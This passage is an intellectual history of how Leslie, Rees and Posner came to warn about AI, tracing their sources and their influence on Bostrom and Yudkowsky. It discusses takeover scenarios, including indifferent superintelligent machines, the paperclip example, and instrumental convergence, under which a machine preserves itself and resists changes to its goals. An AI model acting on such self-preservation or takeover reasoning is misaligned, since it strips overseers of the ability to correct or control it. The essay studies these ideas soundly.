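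Expertise doesn't explain Rees's priorities either. In the New Statesman lecture he said that man-made threats took him far outside his "comfort zone", and an astronomer has no more training in virology than in computing. His background shows more in the later chapters, where, according to Turney, cosmology gradually takes over. Expertise explains Leslie's priorities better. When he reached the prospect of machines replacing us, he turned almost at once to consciousness and ethics, the parts of the problem that a philosopher could discuss with authority.

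Posner and Rees may have feared seeming unserious, since both had reputations to protect. Rosen reports that Posner assured readers he had not become "an apocalyptic visionary", and Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Reviews like Rosen's show that the fear would have been reasonable. But Posner included robots that keep humans in zoos, which an author determined to avoid ridicule would have cut.

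This fear is also hard to tell from honest doubt, because either could lead a careful writer to keep the passage short. Even the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whom Burden quotes, admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own views. Rees's comparison of the singularity to the Rapture sounds more like doubt than embarrassment.

The lack of an obvious policy doesn't explain how Rees weighed the dangers, because he gave the most attention to one he could do little about. Turney complained that Rees had few solutions beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting the kind of surveillance once found only in police states. Leslie also discussed disasters that no government could prevent, such as a nearby supernova.

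Posner was writing for policymakers, and he probably gave AI less weight than his four main risks because it gave them no comparable decision to make. For the main risks, they had to decide how much to spend on finding asteroids, whether to run a collider, how heavily to tax emissions, and how far to restrict civil liberties to prevent a biological attack. Even in 2008, the conference participants disagreed about whether policymakers should avoid funding emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology or start crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

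## Did the three authors reach their concern about AI independently?

A writer could be independent of the transhumanists in three ways: by staying outside their circles, by not using their writings, or by working out for himself why intelligent machines are dangerous. None of the three authors seems to have belonged to transhumanist circles. Rees and Posner drew on Kurzweil, whom transhumanists read and admired, and Leslie probably drew on Moravec. Posner took a forecast from Kurzweil but seems to have worked out most of the argument for danger himself. Leslie took his forecast from AI researchers and made his own objection to the future they wanted. Rees added the least about machines and mostly weighed what others had predicted.

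Their opinions make it unlikely that Leslie, Rees or Posner belonged to the transhumanist movement. Leslie thought bad philosophy lay behind the wish to replace humans with computers, Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe", and Posner doubted that becoming a near-god would be a benefit. Rees's outlook was the closest to transhumanism, because he valued the "post-human potential" that a catastrophe might destroy, but as a cosmologist used to thinking in billions of years, he could have reached that view without joining the movement.

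Agreement is better evidence when people have reached it separately. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said he compiled his timeline of early ideas about AI risk because it could help people judge how often others come to such conclusions independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer is twice as likely to warn about machines if the danger is real as if it is not. Three independent warnings then multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all three writers are repeating a single source, their warnings multiply the odds only by 2.

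Even the 2 may be too high. When Bostrom compared the three books' overall estimates with his own, he suggested that publication bias might explain why all three were so alarming, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. The same applies to AI, since anyone who surveys every possible catastrophe will probably include intelligent machines whether or not they are dangerous.

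### The researchers behind Leslie's warning

In his 1996 article, Leslie wrote that "several" AI researchers, whom he did not name, thought it might be good for computers to replace us. Moravec is the obvious candidate for one of them. A passage from *Mind Children* that The New Atlantis uses as an epigraph describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and Moravec insisted that this future would not be oblivion.

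Moravec's timeline also fits Leslie's account. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec wrote that the best robots of the day had the intelligence of insects, but he expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years. The researchers Leslie mentioned expected computers to overtake us "during the coming century". *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a profile of Moravec published in *Wired* in October 1995, four months before Leslie's article, gave 2040 as his date for robots with human-level intelligence, which he expected to then displace us. Leslie could have learned about Moravec from this profile. But Leslie's book came out in March 1996, and he had probably finished most of it before the profile appeared. *Mind Children*, by then eight years old, is a likelier source for the book.

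The match isn't perfect. Moravec's argument for rushing ahead was that a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving plagues and asteroids, whereas the researchers Leslie described thought that computers could be happier than humans. Leslie may have been combining several people's views, as his wording suggests, or he may have put the case for replacement in the terms a utilitarian philosopher would find most persuasive.

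If Leslie did rely on Moravec, his source was a university roboticist whose book Harvard University Press had published, and he did not need to know that transhumanism existed. Leslie took the forecast from Moravec and the others, but he rejected their conclusion and added his own doubt about machine consciousness.

### What Rees read, and whether he read Leslie

Rees's sources are easier to identify because he named Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy in his book. Whether he also used Moravec is less clear, but a scientist could hardly have followed the subject at the time without coming across the work of both Moravec and Kurzweil. Casti (1999) reviewed their new books together for *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*. He opened with the estimate that about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and wrote that, if the two books were right, our time as the leading intellectual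 force on the planet was nearly over too. Rees, an astronomer, could have read this review in the leading journal of his profession, but nothing shows that he did.

Rees read these writers as an outsider. His comparison of the singularity to the Rapture resembles a theory that Geraci and Robinson describe in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. On this theory, Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both the texts and the forecasts begin with a world divided in two, which for the technologists means mind against body and software against hardware. In the forecasts, mortal bodies and slow brains alienate people until they escape death by uploading their minds into a glorious new world made of computation. The theory suggests that Rees's comparison was more than an insult and identified a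 real feature of the forecasts, though a believer in the singularity could reply that an idea's origin does not make it false.

The best-known sentence in the literature on AI risk is Good's 1965 claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Rees's foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) contains almost the same words about a superintelligent machine but does not mention Good. It also leaves out Good's condition, which Burden quotes in full, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so the sentence becomes mostly a promise. Rees may have found it in Good, in Vinge, who drew heavily on Good, or in Bostrom, who used a version of it. The foreword appeared five years after Rees's book, so it doesn't show what he had read by 2003.

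Rees had very probably read Leslie. Rees's book has a chapter called "The Doomsday Philosophers", and the title very likely refers to Leslie, the philosopher who had written a book about the doomsday argument. It may also refer to Bostrom, whose book on such arguments, *Anthropic Bias*, had appeared in 2002. The other people Leslie's article credited with the argument were scientists: Carter, a cosmologist, and Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist who had rediscovered it.

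Leslie had read Rees too. In his 1999 summary of the dangers, Leslie cited "a recent book by England's Astronomer Royal" for the possibility that a high-energy experiment might upset a field that fills all of space. The Astronomer Royal was Rees, and the book came out several years before *Our Final Century*. The two surveys therefore aren't independent on physics, and probably not on the doomsday argument. There is no similar sign that either man influenced the other on AI. Leslie mentioned computers replacing humans in the same sentence as the physics experiment, but cited Rees only for the experiment.

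### Did Posner know only Kurzweil?

Muehlhauser made the strongest case for independence in his post on Posner for MIRI. He wrote that Posner's analysis "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition" but agrees with many of its basic points. According to Muehlhauser, Posner "seems to know only of Ray Kurzweil." He seemed unaware of the earlier work of Good, Ed Fredkin, Roger Clarke, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, James Gips, Blay Whitby, Diana Gordon, Chris Harper and Colin Allen, and also of Moravec, Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

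If this is right, it is impressive that Posner, a judge with no background in computing, worked out from one optimistic book that machines cleverer than us might treat us as we treat chimpanzees, and that they would not need to be conscious to do so.

Muehlhauser inferred from Posner's silence that he was unaware of these authors, and did not explain how he checked. His wording also becomes more certain through the list, from authors Posner "does not appear to be aware of" to those he "is not even aware of". Posner's endnotes are the natural place to check. A citation of Joy, for example, would refute the claim about Joy, but the absence of one would not prove that Posner had never heard of him. People read many things that they don't cite, and magazine essays are especially easy to leave out.

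As a federal judge, Posner could easily have missed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which came from a new and little-known institute. He could also have missed Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom first wrote in 2001 and published the following year in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It is harder to believe that he missed Moravec's 1999 book, *Robot*, since newspapers had reviewed it and its publisher, Oxford University Press, later published Posner's book. It is even harder to believe that he missed Joy's essay, because it was the best-known popular warning about robots, nanotechnology and engineered organisms, and Posner discussed all three.

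The other names on the list, from Good to Allen, are less useful as a test. Posner's failure to mention them hardly shows that he was outside the tradition, because Yudkowsky, who was at its centre, had not cited any of them in *Creating Friendly AI* either.

"Only Kurzweil" is also slightly too strong, because Posner was answering Friedman when he wrote about near-gods, and Friedman was therefore at least one other source for his ideas about the distant effects of technology. But their exchange was about the benefits of rapid progress, so it doesn't weaken the claim that Posner worked out the danger from robots for himself. *The Matrix* probably contributed more to his thinking about that danger, since a rebellion by self-aware machines is more familiar from films than from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

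Muehlhauser did not mention Leslie or Rees. This is a serious gap, because their books are the most obvious precedents for Posner's. In 1996 Leslie discussed accelerators, nanotechnology and computers within a few paragraphs of each other, and Posner gave the same three as his examples of scientific accidents. The American edition of Rees's book came out the year before Posner's *Catastrophe*. The overlap doesn't prove that Posner borrowed from either man, since all three topics were widely discussed by then. If Posner did read them, he could have learned that robots belong in a survey of catastrophes, but his point about chimpanzees could not have come from Leslie's short account of computers, which gave no reason why a machine would harm us.

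### The same few technologists

The case against independence is that all three authors relied on a very small group of people, some of whom had influenced others in the group. Rees used Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, Posner used Kurzweil, and Leslie probably used Moravec. Vinge built on Good, and Joy became worried after meeting Kurzweil and reading his book. Treating Leslie, Rees and Posner as three separate sources for the claim that superintelligence is coming therefore means counting Good, Moravec and their readers several times.

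The technologists were also close to transhumanism, at least as transhumanists saw it. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of "classical and contemporary" writings, reprinted Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013). The essay makes a comparison like Posner's, saying that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Posner may have met this remark at second hand, but chimpanzees, our nearest relatives, are the obvious choice, so two writers could easily have thought of them separately.

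This argument is convincing about the forecast. None of the three had the expertise to predict when machines would match human beings, so all of them had to take the prediction from someone else. Their agreement that it might happen in the twenty-first century therefore adds almost nothing to the technologists' own evidence.

Kurzweil is a much less convincing source for the three authors' concern about the danger, because his work was a poor guide to why superintelligent machines might kill us. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the sake of greater knowledge. Kurzweil answers "Yeah, basically", and doesn't develop the point. According to Maisonneuve (2010), Yudkowsky used to go to futurist meetings and ask Kurzweil from the audience whether the singularity would be good or bad, and what people could do about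 it. Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil's singularity just continued the last century's progress, leading to "luxuries" such as superintelligent servants. Yudkowsky's own version was potentially frightening and required people to intervene.

Maisonneuve tells the story from Yudkowsky's side, and Kurzweil might have remembered it differently. Still, it shows how different the forecast was from the warning. Someone who read only Kurzweil would learn that computers were about to overtake us, but would have to work out why that was alarming, as Posner did.

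A writer could borrow from technologists without borrowing from transhumanists. Good published his argument in 1965, 26 years before the Extropians' mailing list opened. According to Burden, the mathematician John von Neumann was using the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew on this older work, as Rees did through Vinge. The three books could therefore resemble the transhumanists' writings because both have the same sources, even if neither group had read the other.

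### How the arguments compare

An author who borrows an argument usually keeps some of its details, so comparing the details helps check who had read whom. In the table below, the Bostrom and Yudkowsky column covers their work up to 2004, except where it gives a later date.

| Element | Good | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Leslie | Rees | Posner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Yes, from 1959 | Yes | None reported | Met it in Vinge and Kurzweil, and was sceptical | Machines "roar past" us, with no mechanism reported |
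| Harm through indifference | Not stressed | Yes | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Danger without consciousness | Yes, a pointless world | Yes | Yes, a loss of value | None reported | Yes, a power to destroy |
| Instrumental convergence | Partly, in 1970 | Full statement in 2012 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Difficulty of specifying goals | Partly | Yes | None reported | Perhaps, as "innocent error" | Only "carefully programmed" |

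Yudkowsky was most concerned about speed. In the passage that Burden quotes as Yudkowsky's "default scenario", the first AI able to modify itself soon has "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and everything then depends on that one machine's goals. Posner describes robots as a class of beings that surpass us, as one species might surpass another, and his argument doesn't require the first of them to determine the outcome.

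Leslie and Posner both mentioned consciousness, Leslie in a point about value and Posner in one about power. Good had made Leslie's point in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. Good wrote that if machines took over and people died out, machine society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but with "no one there to be interested".

Good gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He thought it preferable to many past human societies, whose utility was negative because most people lived in misery while a few lived in pomp. Leslie could accept this arithmetic and still see a fall to zero as a terrible loss, because he believed that human life was worth continuing. Nothing suggests that Leslie had read Good on this, and the claim that computers will be happier than people could easily have led him to ask whether computers can be happy.

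None of the three appears to have used instrumental convergence, but this is weak evidence that they worked independently, because the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and then Bostrom stated the general idea only after 2004. Earlier readers could have found only particular cases, such as Good's remark about the off switch. Omohundro proposed that a machine with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal. The last tendency is nearly the opposite of Posner's rebellion, since a machine that resists changes to its goal has no reason to reconsider what its designers built it to do.

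The difficulty of specifying goals is better evidence, because people had written about it before 2004. In 1959 Good wanted machines to have the aim of serving people. By 1982 he doubted that anybody knew how to put ethics into a machine, because philosophers had failed to solve the underlying problems in 2,500 years. He suggested that people might have to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. Bostrom's 2002 paper described a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator because somebody gave it the wrong final goal.

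Posner's phrase "carefully programmed" does not address this problem. Burden illustrates the difficulty with Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only task is to make paperclips, and which turns the earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown would not prevent this, because the machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly. If each count independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that every count is wrong is one in a million after two counts and one in a billion after three. Each further count makes an error slightly less likely, so a machine with no other goal has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. This can happen even when the code contains no mistakes and the request sounds safe.

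Yudkowsky proposed a solution in 2004, the year *Catastrophe* was published. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He left many questions open, including how much people would have to agree. But if Posner had read this work, or even Bostrom's 90-word entry of 2002, he would probably not have treated careful programming as a sufficient precaution without further comment. This omission supports Muehlhauser's claim about Posner better than Muehlhauser's list of names does.

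Leslie and Posner gave different reasons for concern, so neither confirms the other's argument. Leslie could be right that replacement by unconscious machines would be a disaster even if Posner were wrong about how robots would behave. Anyone who finds both arguments plausible has two separate reasons to worry.

### Leslie's influence on Bostrom

One of the books also influenced the transhumanists. In their 2008 acknowledgements, Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer in Belgrade, thank Leslie "for stimulating our interest in extreme risk many years ago". Because the two editors thank him jointly, this doesn't show exactly when or how Leslie influenced Bostrom, but other documents narrow it down.

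Bostrom joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1995 and learned about AI there. Leslie's book came out in March 1996. In 1997 Bostrom published his first philosophical paper, *Predictions from Philosophy?*, in which he argued that philosophers could be useful by trying to predict the future. His three examples of suitable problems were the doomsday argument, the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of alien civilisations) and superintelligence. In August 1998 he was debating Leslie's book with Hanson and asking whether machine minds belong in the same reference class as ours. His *Anthropic Bias* and *Existential Risks* appeared in 2002. When Bostrom later summarised Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction, he cited *Anthropic Bias* alongside Leslie's book for the doomsday argument.

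Bostrom probably did not get his concern about AI from Leslie, since he had come across the subject a year before Leslie's book appeared. His questions in the 1997 paper also go well beyond Leslie's paragraph on computers. He asked whether a superintelligence could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against it, whether one such machine could control another, and whether people could program one in advance to be good.

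Leslie more probably influenced how Bostrom treated extinction than what he thought about AI. *The End of the World* gave Bostrom an example of an academic philosopher who surveyed every way the human race might end, estimated the total probability, and argued that preventing it mattered. Bostrom's 2002 paper has much the same form, although he moved AI close to the top of the list and extended the subject to include the loss of humanity's potential. The resemblance could have other causes, since a survey is a natural way to write about many dangers. But the acknowledgement thanks Leslie for an interest in "extreme risk", which is better evidence that he influenced Bostrom's treatment of extinction than his views on AI.

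Leslie's agreement with Bostrom is weak independent support for Bostrom's view, because Bostrom had learned from him. Unlike Rees and Posner, though, Leslie could not have taken anything from Bostrom's published philosophy, since Leslie's book came out a year before Bostrom's first paper.

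## What did later work on AI risk take from these books?

Later writers borrowed a good deal about extinction from the three books, but very little about AI. Bostrom praised all three but cited other people on AI. Yudkowsky, writing about AI as a global risk, could find no major work on the subject.

### Three serious books but no major works

In *The Future of Humanity*, an article for a reference book on the philosophy of technology, Bostrom complained that existential risks had received less scholarly attention than they deserved. He listed the recent exceptions as "three serious books and one major paper". The paper was his own *Existential Risks*, which had called it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster this century below 25 per cent. Citing a philosopher, a president of the Royal Society and an eminent judge probably helped him persuade other philosophers that the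 subject was respectable.

Yudkowsky (2006) found much less to cite. In a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he wrote that there was "virtually no discussion" of the topic in the technical literature. He said he had not neglected the major works, because as far as he could tell "there are no existing major works to cite". He dated this claim to January 2006, when all three books had been out for more than a year.

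Bostrom and Yudkowsky could both be sincere because they were judging different subjects. Bostrom meant existential risk as a whole, on which Leslie offered an ethical argument, a probability and a long list of dangers. Yudkowsky meant the risk from AI, which Leslie covered in about a paragraph of his article and one entry in the list. The phrase "technical literature" also excludes surveys for general readers, regardless of quality.

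Bostrom's citations support Yudkowsky. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's chapter, then unpublished, when he wrote that superintelligent machines might determine whether humanity has a future. He cited Vinge and an earlier paper of his own for the claim that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and Moravec for the idea that artificial minds might dominate the remote future. He used the three books only for their estimates of the total risk.

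Yudkowsky knew of at least one work on Bostrom's list, since his other chapter for the same volume, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), includes *Existential Risks* in its bibliography. He presumably didn't count Bostrom's paper as a major work on AI because its entry on superintelligence was only about 90 words long.

It is less clear whether Yudkowsky had read Leslie, Rees or Posner, but several people who commented on his AI chapter knew their books. He thanks McCluskey, who had complained in his review of Posner that AI got too little attention, Hanson, who had reread Leslie in 1998, and Bostrom. In June 2006 he also sent both drafts to several transhumanist and AI mailing lists, in a message titled *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), and asked readers to report "any gross mistakes". The claim about major works was still in the draft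 of 31 August. Apparently nobody had persuaded him that one of the three books was an exception, though many of these readers shared his outlook and may not have tried.

The claim makes the subject look newer than it was. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965, Vinge had explained in 1993 why locking up a superhuman machine might fail, and Joy's essay had been famous for nearly six years. Yudkowsky acknowledged earlier work by citing Vinge in the chapter. He seems to have meant that nobody had yet worked through the risk in detail, which is fair to say of Leslie, Rees and Posner.

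Bostrom still treated AI as part of a larger subject, even with audiences who cared mainly about AI. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute hosted, he gave a talk called "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence". According to the transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he told the audience that the talk would mainly be about existential risks, which he called his "distinctive perspective".

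That perspective resembled Leslie's, but Bostrom organised the dangers differently. Leslie sorted them by origin and by how widely people recognised them, and Posner sorted them by cause. In 2002 Bostrom sorted them by scope (how many people are at risk), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability. He also thought a risk more serious, other things equal, if human action could make it much more or less likely. People cannot prevent a nearby supernova, but they can affect the risk from a machine they have not yet built. This may be one reason why AI ranked so much higher in Bostrom's survey than in Leslie's.

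### The 2008 volume

Bostrom and Cirkovic edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Rees wrote the foreword, Posner wrote a chapter on public policy, and Yudkowsky wrote the two chapters he had drafted in 2006. Leslie did not write for the book, but the editors thanked him in it.

Posner's chapter introduces the problem of disasters that policymakers neglect with the Indian Ocean tsunami, the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, the asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908, and abrupt global warming, which he promised to discuss later. Intelligent machines are not among these examples, although the chapter was an obvious place to say more about them, and they may come up further on. His description of neglected disasters would cover them, since it includes those of "unknown probability" that would cause enormous losses.

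One of Posner's calculations shows why annual probabilities are hard to apply to AI. Engineers had put the chance of the New Orleans flood at 0.33 per cent a year, which Posner converted into almost 10 per cent over thirty years. The calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.0033)^30, gives about 9.4 per cent and assumes that the chance is the same every year. The chance that superintelligent robots destroy humanity is zero until someone can build them and might then be high, so an annual average would be of little use to a government deciding when to act.

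Yudkowsky had seen the same difficulty but drew a different lesson. He wrote that there were no statistics on AI disasters, as there were for asteroids, and no well-confirmed model that could rule them out, as there might be for an accident in a physics laboratory. He thought this made AI more worrying, because people are more prone to bias when information is sparse. That argument works only if the biases make people complacent. Some do, since nobody remembers a human extinction, but a vivid film about killer robots could make people overestimate the risk.

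Yudkowsky also worried that people would fear AI for the wrong reasons. Much of his AI chapter is about anthropomorphism, or expecting human traits in things that aren't human. One of his examples is Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix* who seems unemotional until he tells a prisoner how much humanity disgusts him, and makes the facial expression that people everywhere use for disgust. Posner, who was fond of the film, suggested that self-aware robots would resent taking orders from "a dumber species". That suggestion is open to the same criticism, though Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have had Posner in mind.

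Yudkowsky's answer applies even to robots that can rewrite their own goals. He used the example of old science-fiction magazines that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, although a giant insect would have no reason to find a woman attractive. An advanced insect might be able to re-engineer itself to like soft skin, but Yudkowsky asked why it would want to, given that it likes hard shells. Posner's robots would likewise need a reason to give themselves goals that led them to rebel.

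People apparently make this mistake even when they know better. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Barrett and Keil's subjects said they believed God could attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him do one thing after another. Another group heard similar stories about "Uncomp", an imaginary superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. They also made it too human, though significantly less so.

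Posner and Yudkowsky both used chimpanzees in discussing intelligent machines. Posner used them to show how little regard robots might have for us. Yudkowsky joked that few chief executives or professors are chimpanzees, and argued that even social skills depend on intelligence. People who hear "superintelligence" and picture a brilliant but unworldly professor therefore underestimate it, because the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between humans and other animals. Indifferent robots are dangerous only if they are powerful. Posner seems to have assumed they would be, and Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to think so.

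Yudkowsky also described in more detail the kind of accident that Posner had in mind when he classed robots with particle accelerators. Researchers might accumulate algorithms that work without understanding how the whole system operates, and still believe that the result will be friendly. He thought the disaster would come from their confidence, because their ignorance would not be deadly if they were aware of it. Rees's phrase "innocent error" could cover this case, but Yudkowsky explained how the error would happen.

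Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases defends general surveys of risk, although he does not present it as a defence of anyone's book. He argues that a single field should study asteroids, engineered viruses and physics disasters, which have little in common, because people make the same mistakes about all of them. Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction with the word "Nuts!", and the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Yudkowsky wanted any committee that assesses a possible catastrophe to include someone who knows this history. He wanted that person to be an expert in the particular danger as well, and Leslie, Rees and Posner were not experts on AI.

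Lists of dangers also correct people's tendency to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. With seven independent dangers of 10 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 per cent. Leslie listed 27 dangers but declined to combine them mathematically, so his readers might have gone on thinking of each one as remote.

Yudkowsky had moved closer to Rees on one point. He admitted that he had once given a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and now thought the statement "complete gibberish". Rees had doubted forecasts of this kind in 2003. But Yudkowsky also wrote that whether a mind improves slowly or explosively is a technical question, not one of taste or maturity, and that no psychological diagnosis of the forecasters can settle it. Rees had made such a diagnosis when he compared the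 singularity to the Rapture.

### Rees after 2003

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype. Tallinn admired Yudkowsky, whose writings had made him worry about AI. Yudkowsky had found nothing to cite in general surveys like Rees's.

Rees's 2015 essay, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, is more definite about the distant future than anything he is reported to have written about machines in 2003. He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of organic brains, and that electronic computers face fewer limits. He concluded that human thought would be a short prelude to machine thought. He still left the timing open, and described cautious people, apparently including himself, as expecting the change to take centuries.

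Rees kept to this in *On the Future* (2018), where he wrote that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now will have "any emotional resonance with us". The New Statesman quoted the remark in a 2022 interview, along with his expectation that humans would probably begin to turn from flesh and blood into electronic beings this century. Posner had called something close to this a form of extinction, but Rees described it without Posner's alarm.

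Rees's ranking of near-term dangers hardly changed. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, Rees (2023) noted that computers double their power every two years and that gene-sequencing had become a million times cheaper in twenty years. He gave both as grounds for optimism. The figures also illustrate why he worries so much about biology, since computing power that doubles every two years grows only about a thousandfold in twenty. The comparison is only a rough illustration, because reading genes is much easier than building a virus.

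After Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, the podcast Keen On America interviewed him and Rees on consecutive days. Hinton warned about AI, but Rees was "very skeptical" that it would take over. Rees was more afraid of engineered pathogens, which a small laboratory could make unnoticed, and of a failure in the networks that control electricity and the internet, which could cause society to collapse within "two or three days". He also thought a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years was perhaps more likely than ever.

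Other interviewers have given a different impression. On the website of CSER, the centre Rees co-founded, a podcast host says he asked Rees why he considers AI "one of the foremost existential risks". The host also says that *Our Final Century* gave human beings a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100, although Rees had meant the survival of civilisation. Bostrom's article had repeated the estimate in much the same way. Journalists still use the estimate to introduce Rees. In November 2026, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) described it as even odds "that we'd survive the century".

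Rees was blunter about the singularity in 2026 than in 2003, when he had kept superintelligent robots on his list of threats. In Andriotakis's *Μάρτιν Ρις* ("Martin Rees"), an interview for the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini*, he said he did not expect one. Computers would keep getting better at calculating and processing data, but it was not at all obvious to him that they would act on the real world as Kurzweil imagines and bring about a singularity or the destruction of everything, a scenario he called pure science fiction.

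Thirty years after Leslie's article, Rees saw our dependence on worldwide networks that AI controls as the greatest immediate danger. A malfunction or sabotage could spread through satellite navigation, air traffic control and supply chains, and a large city without electricity or the internet would run out of food within days. Leslie had warned of such breakdowns in 1996, though his example, the millennium bug, soon looked dated. Rees may well have reached the same worry without thinking of Leslie, since the systems had become so much more important.

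Rees's fear of sabotage weakens his case against a takeover. He doubted that computers could act on the real world, but a machine that runs power grids and supply chains already does, without needing a body. He allowed that a saboteur could use such a network to cause worldwide chaos. If so, an AI that controlled the network could do as much damage, and the remaining question is whether it would ever have a reason to. Rees could answer that it wouldn't, but that is a claim about the AI's goals, not its abilities.

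He came closest to discussing goals when he talked about aliens. He suggested that an advanced alien civilisation might be electronic and free of the aggression that Darwinian evolution produced in us. It might live in deep space, thinking deep thoughts, with no interest in conquest. This is a good reply to the idea that machines will have a human lust for power, but it does not answer the instrumental convergence argument that even a peaceful thinker might take a great deal of matter and energy to think more.

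Rees's view of our successors changed more than his ranking of dangers. In 2003 he had left it unclear how he would judge a galaxy of unconscious machines. In 2026 he thought the judgment depended entirely on whether they were conscious. He thought it would be very sad if extremely intelligent robots replaced us and could not appreciate the wonder and beauty of the universe, but that we should welcome them if they could appreciate it better than we can. He said his views on this remained open. Faggella had given the same idea a more confident title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", in *Martin Rees*, an episode of the podcast series Worthy Successor.

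The name of the series repeats Moravec's 1993 description of robots, but the condition about consciousness is Leslie's. Rees now said that high intelligence could exist without consciousness, which might be confined to creatures with biological bodies. He also expected that the descendants who spread through the galaxy would most probably be electronic. If consciousness does require a biological body, this prediction is rather grim, because electronic descendants would not be conscious.

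Leslie and Posner said much less about AI after their books. Leslie's 1999 summary kept only the danger that computers would replace us, and his 2008 and 2010 articles returned to the doomsday argument. Posner's contribution to the 2008 volume discusses a tsunami, a flood and an asteroid, and nothing in it suggests that he ranked robots higher among the risks than he had four years earlier. Rees is the only one of the three whose opinions on AI can be followed up to the present.

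### Which history do the books belong to?

In their history of existential risk studies, the philosophers SJ Beard, who works at the Cambridge centre, and Émile Torres, who became one of the field's sharpest critics, trace its first wave to transhumanism. This origin helps explain Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts the loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. That makes most sense to someone who thinks the potential is enormous and that technology will realise it. The link to transhumanism also explains why Yudkowsky sent his drafts to the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list as well as to AI specialists.

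Leslie came to the subject through cosmology and moral philosophy, and Posner came to it through law and economics, so transhumanism does not explain the interest of either. Leslie matters more to this history because he influenced Bostrom. Even if the first wave had a transhumanist view of the future, part of its interest in extinction came from Leslie, who was not a transhumanist.

Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote a history of a narrower subject, AI existential safety, which they define as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. They add that such risks are more likely to come from future systems that are more capable and more general than today's. Their history runs from Turing's speculations to the emergence of an academic discipline, and it explains well how an argument about intelligent machines acquired formal foundations.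 Rees, who wrote the preface to the book in which the history was published, appears in it as a sceptic about the singularity.

The definition suits only part of what Leslie feared. His computers that control nuclear weapons or crash and paralyse society did not have to be more capable than the machines of 1996, so they are marginal to a history of advanced AI. The definition fits his unconscious successors very well, because their danger is entirely a matter of moral significance. A history of AI ideas is also less suited to explaining why Rees, an astronomer, and Posner, a judge, took up the subject when they did. Explaining that requires looking at the general surveys and at the bombs, comets and colliders that prompted them.

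The instalment of *AI Risk and Opportunity* on humanity's efforts so far is a narrative history by Muehlhauser, organised partly around individuals, with separate sections on Yudkowsky and Hanson. One reader laughed at seeing Yudkowsky's name as the third main heading, thought it premature to put him in "the pantheon of history", and suggested naming the section after his ideas. Another was reminded of a high-school textbook. Muehlhauser was then running Yudkowsky's institute, so the readers had some reason to be wary.

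A history built around a few people can trace how one of them convinced another, and that is a large part of what happened among the Extropians, Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But it has no natural place for outsiders such as Posner, who apparently worked out much of the danger for himself and convinced none of them. Muehlhauser did write about Posner separately, in the post for MIRI that called his analysis independent.

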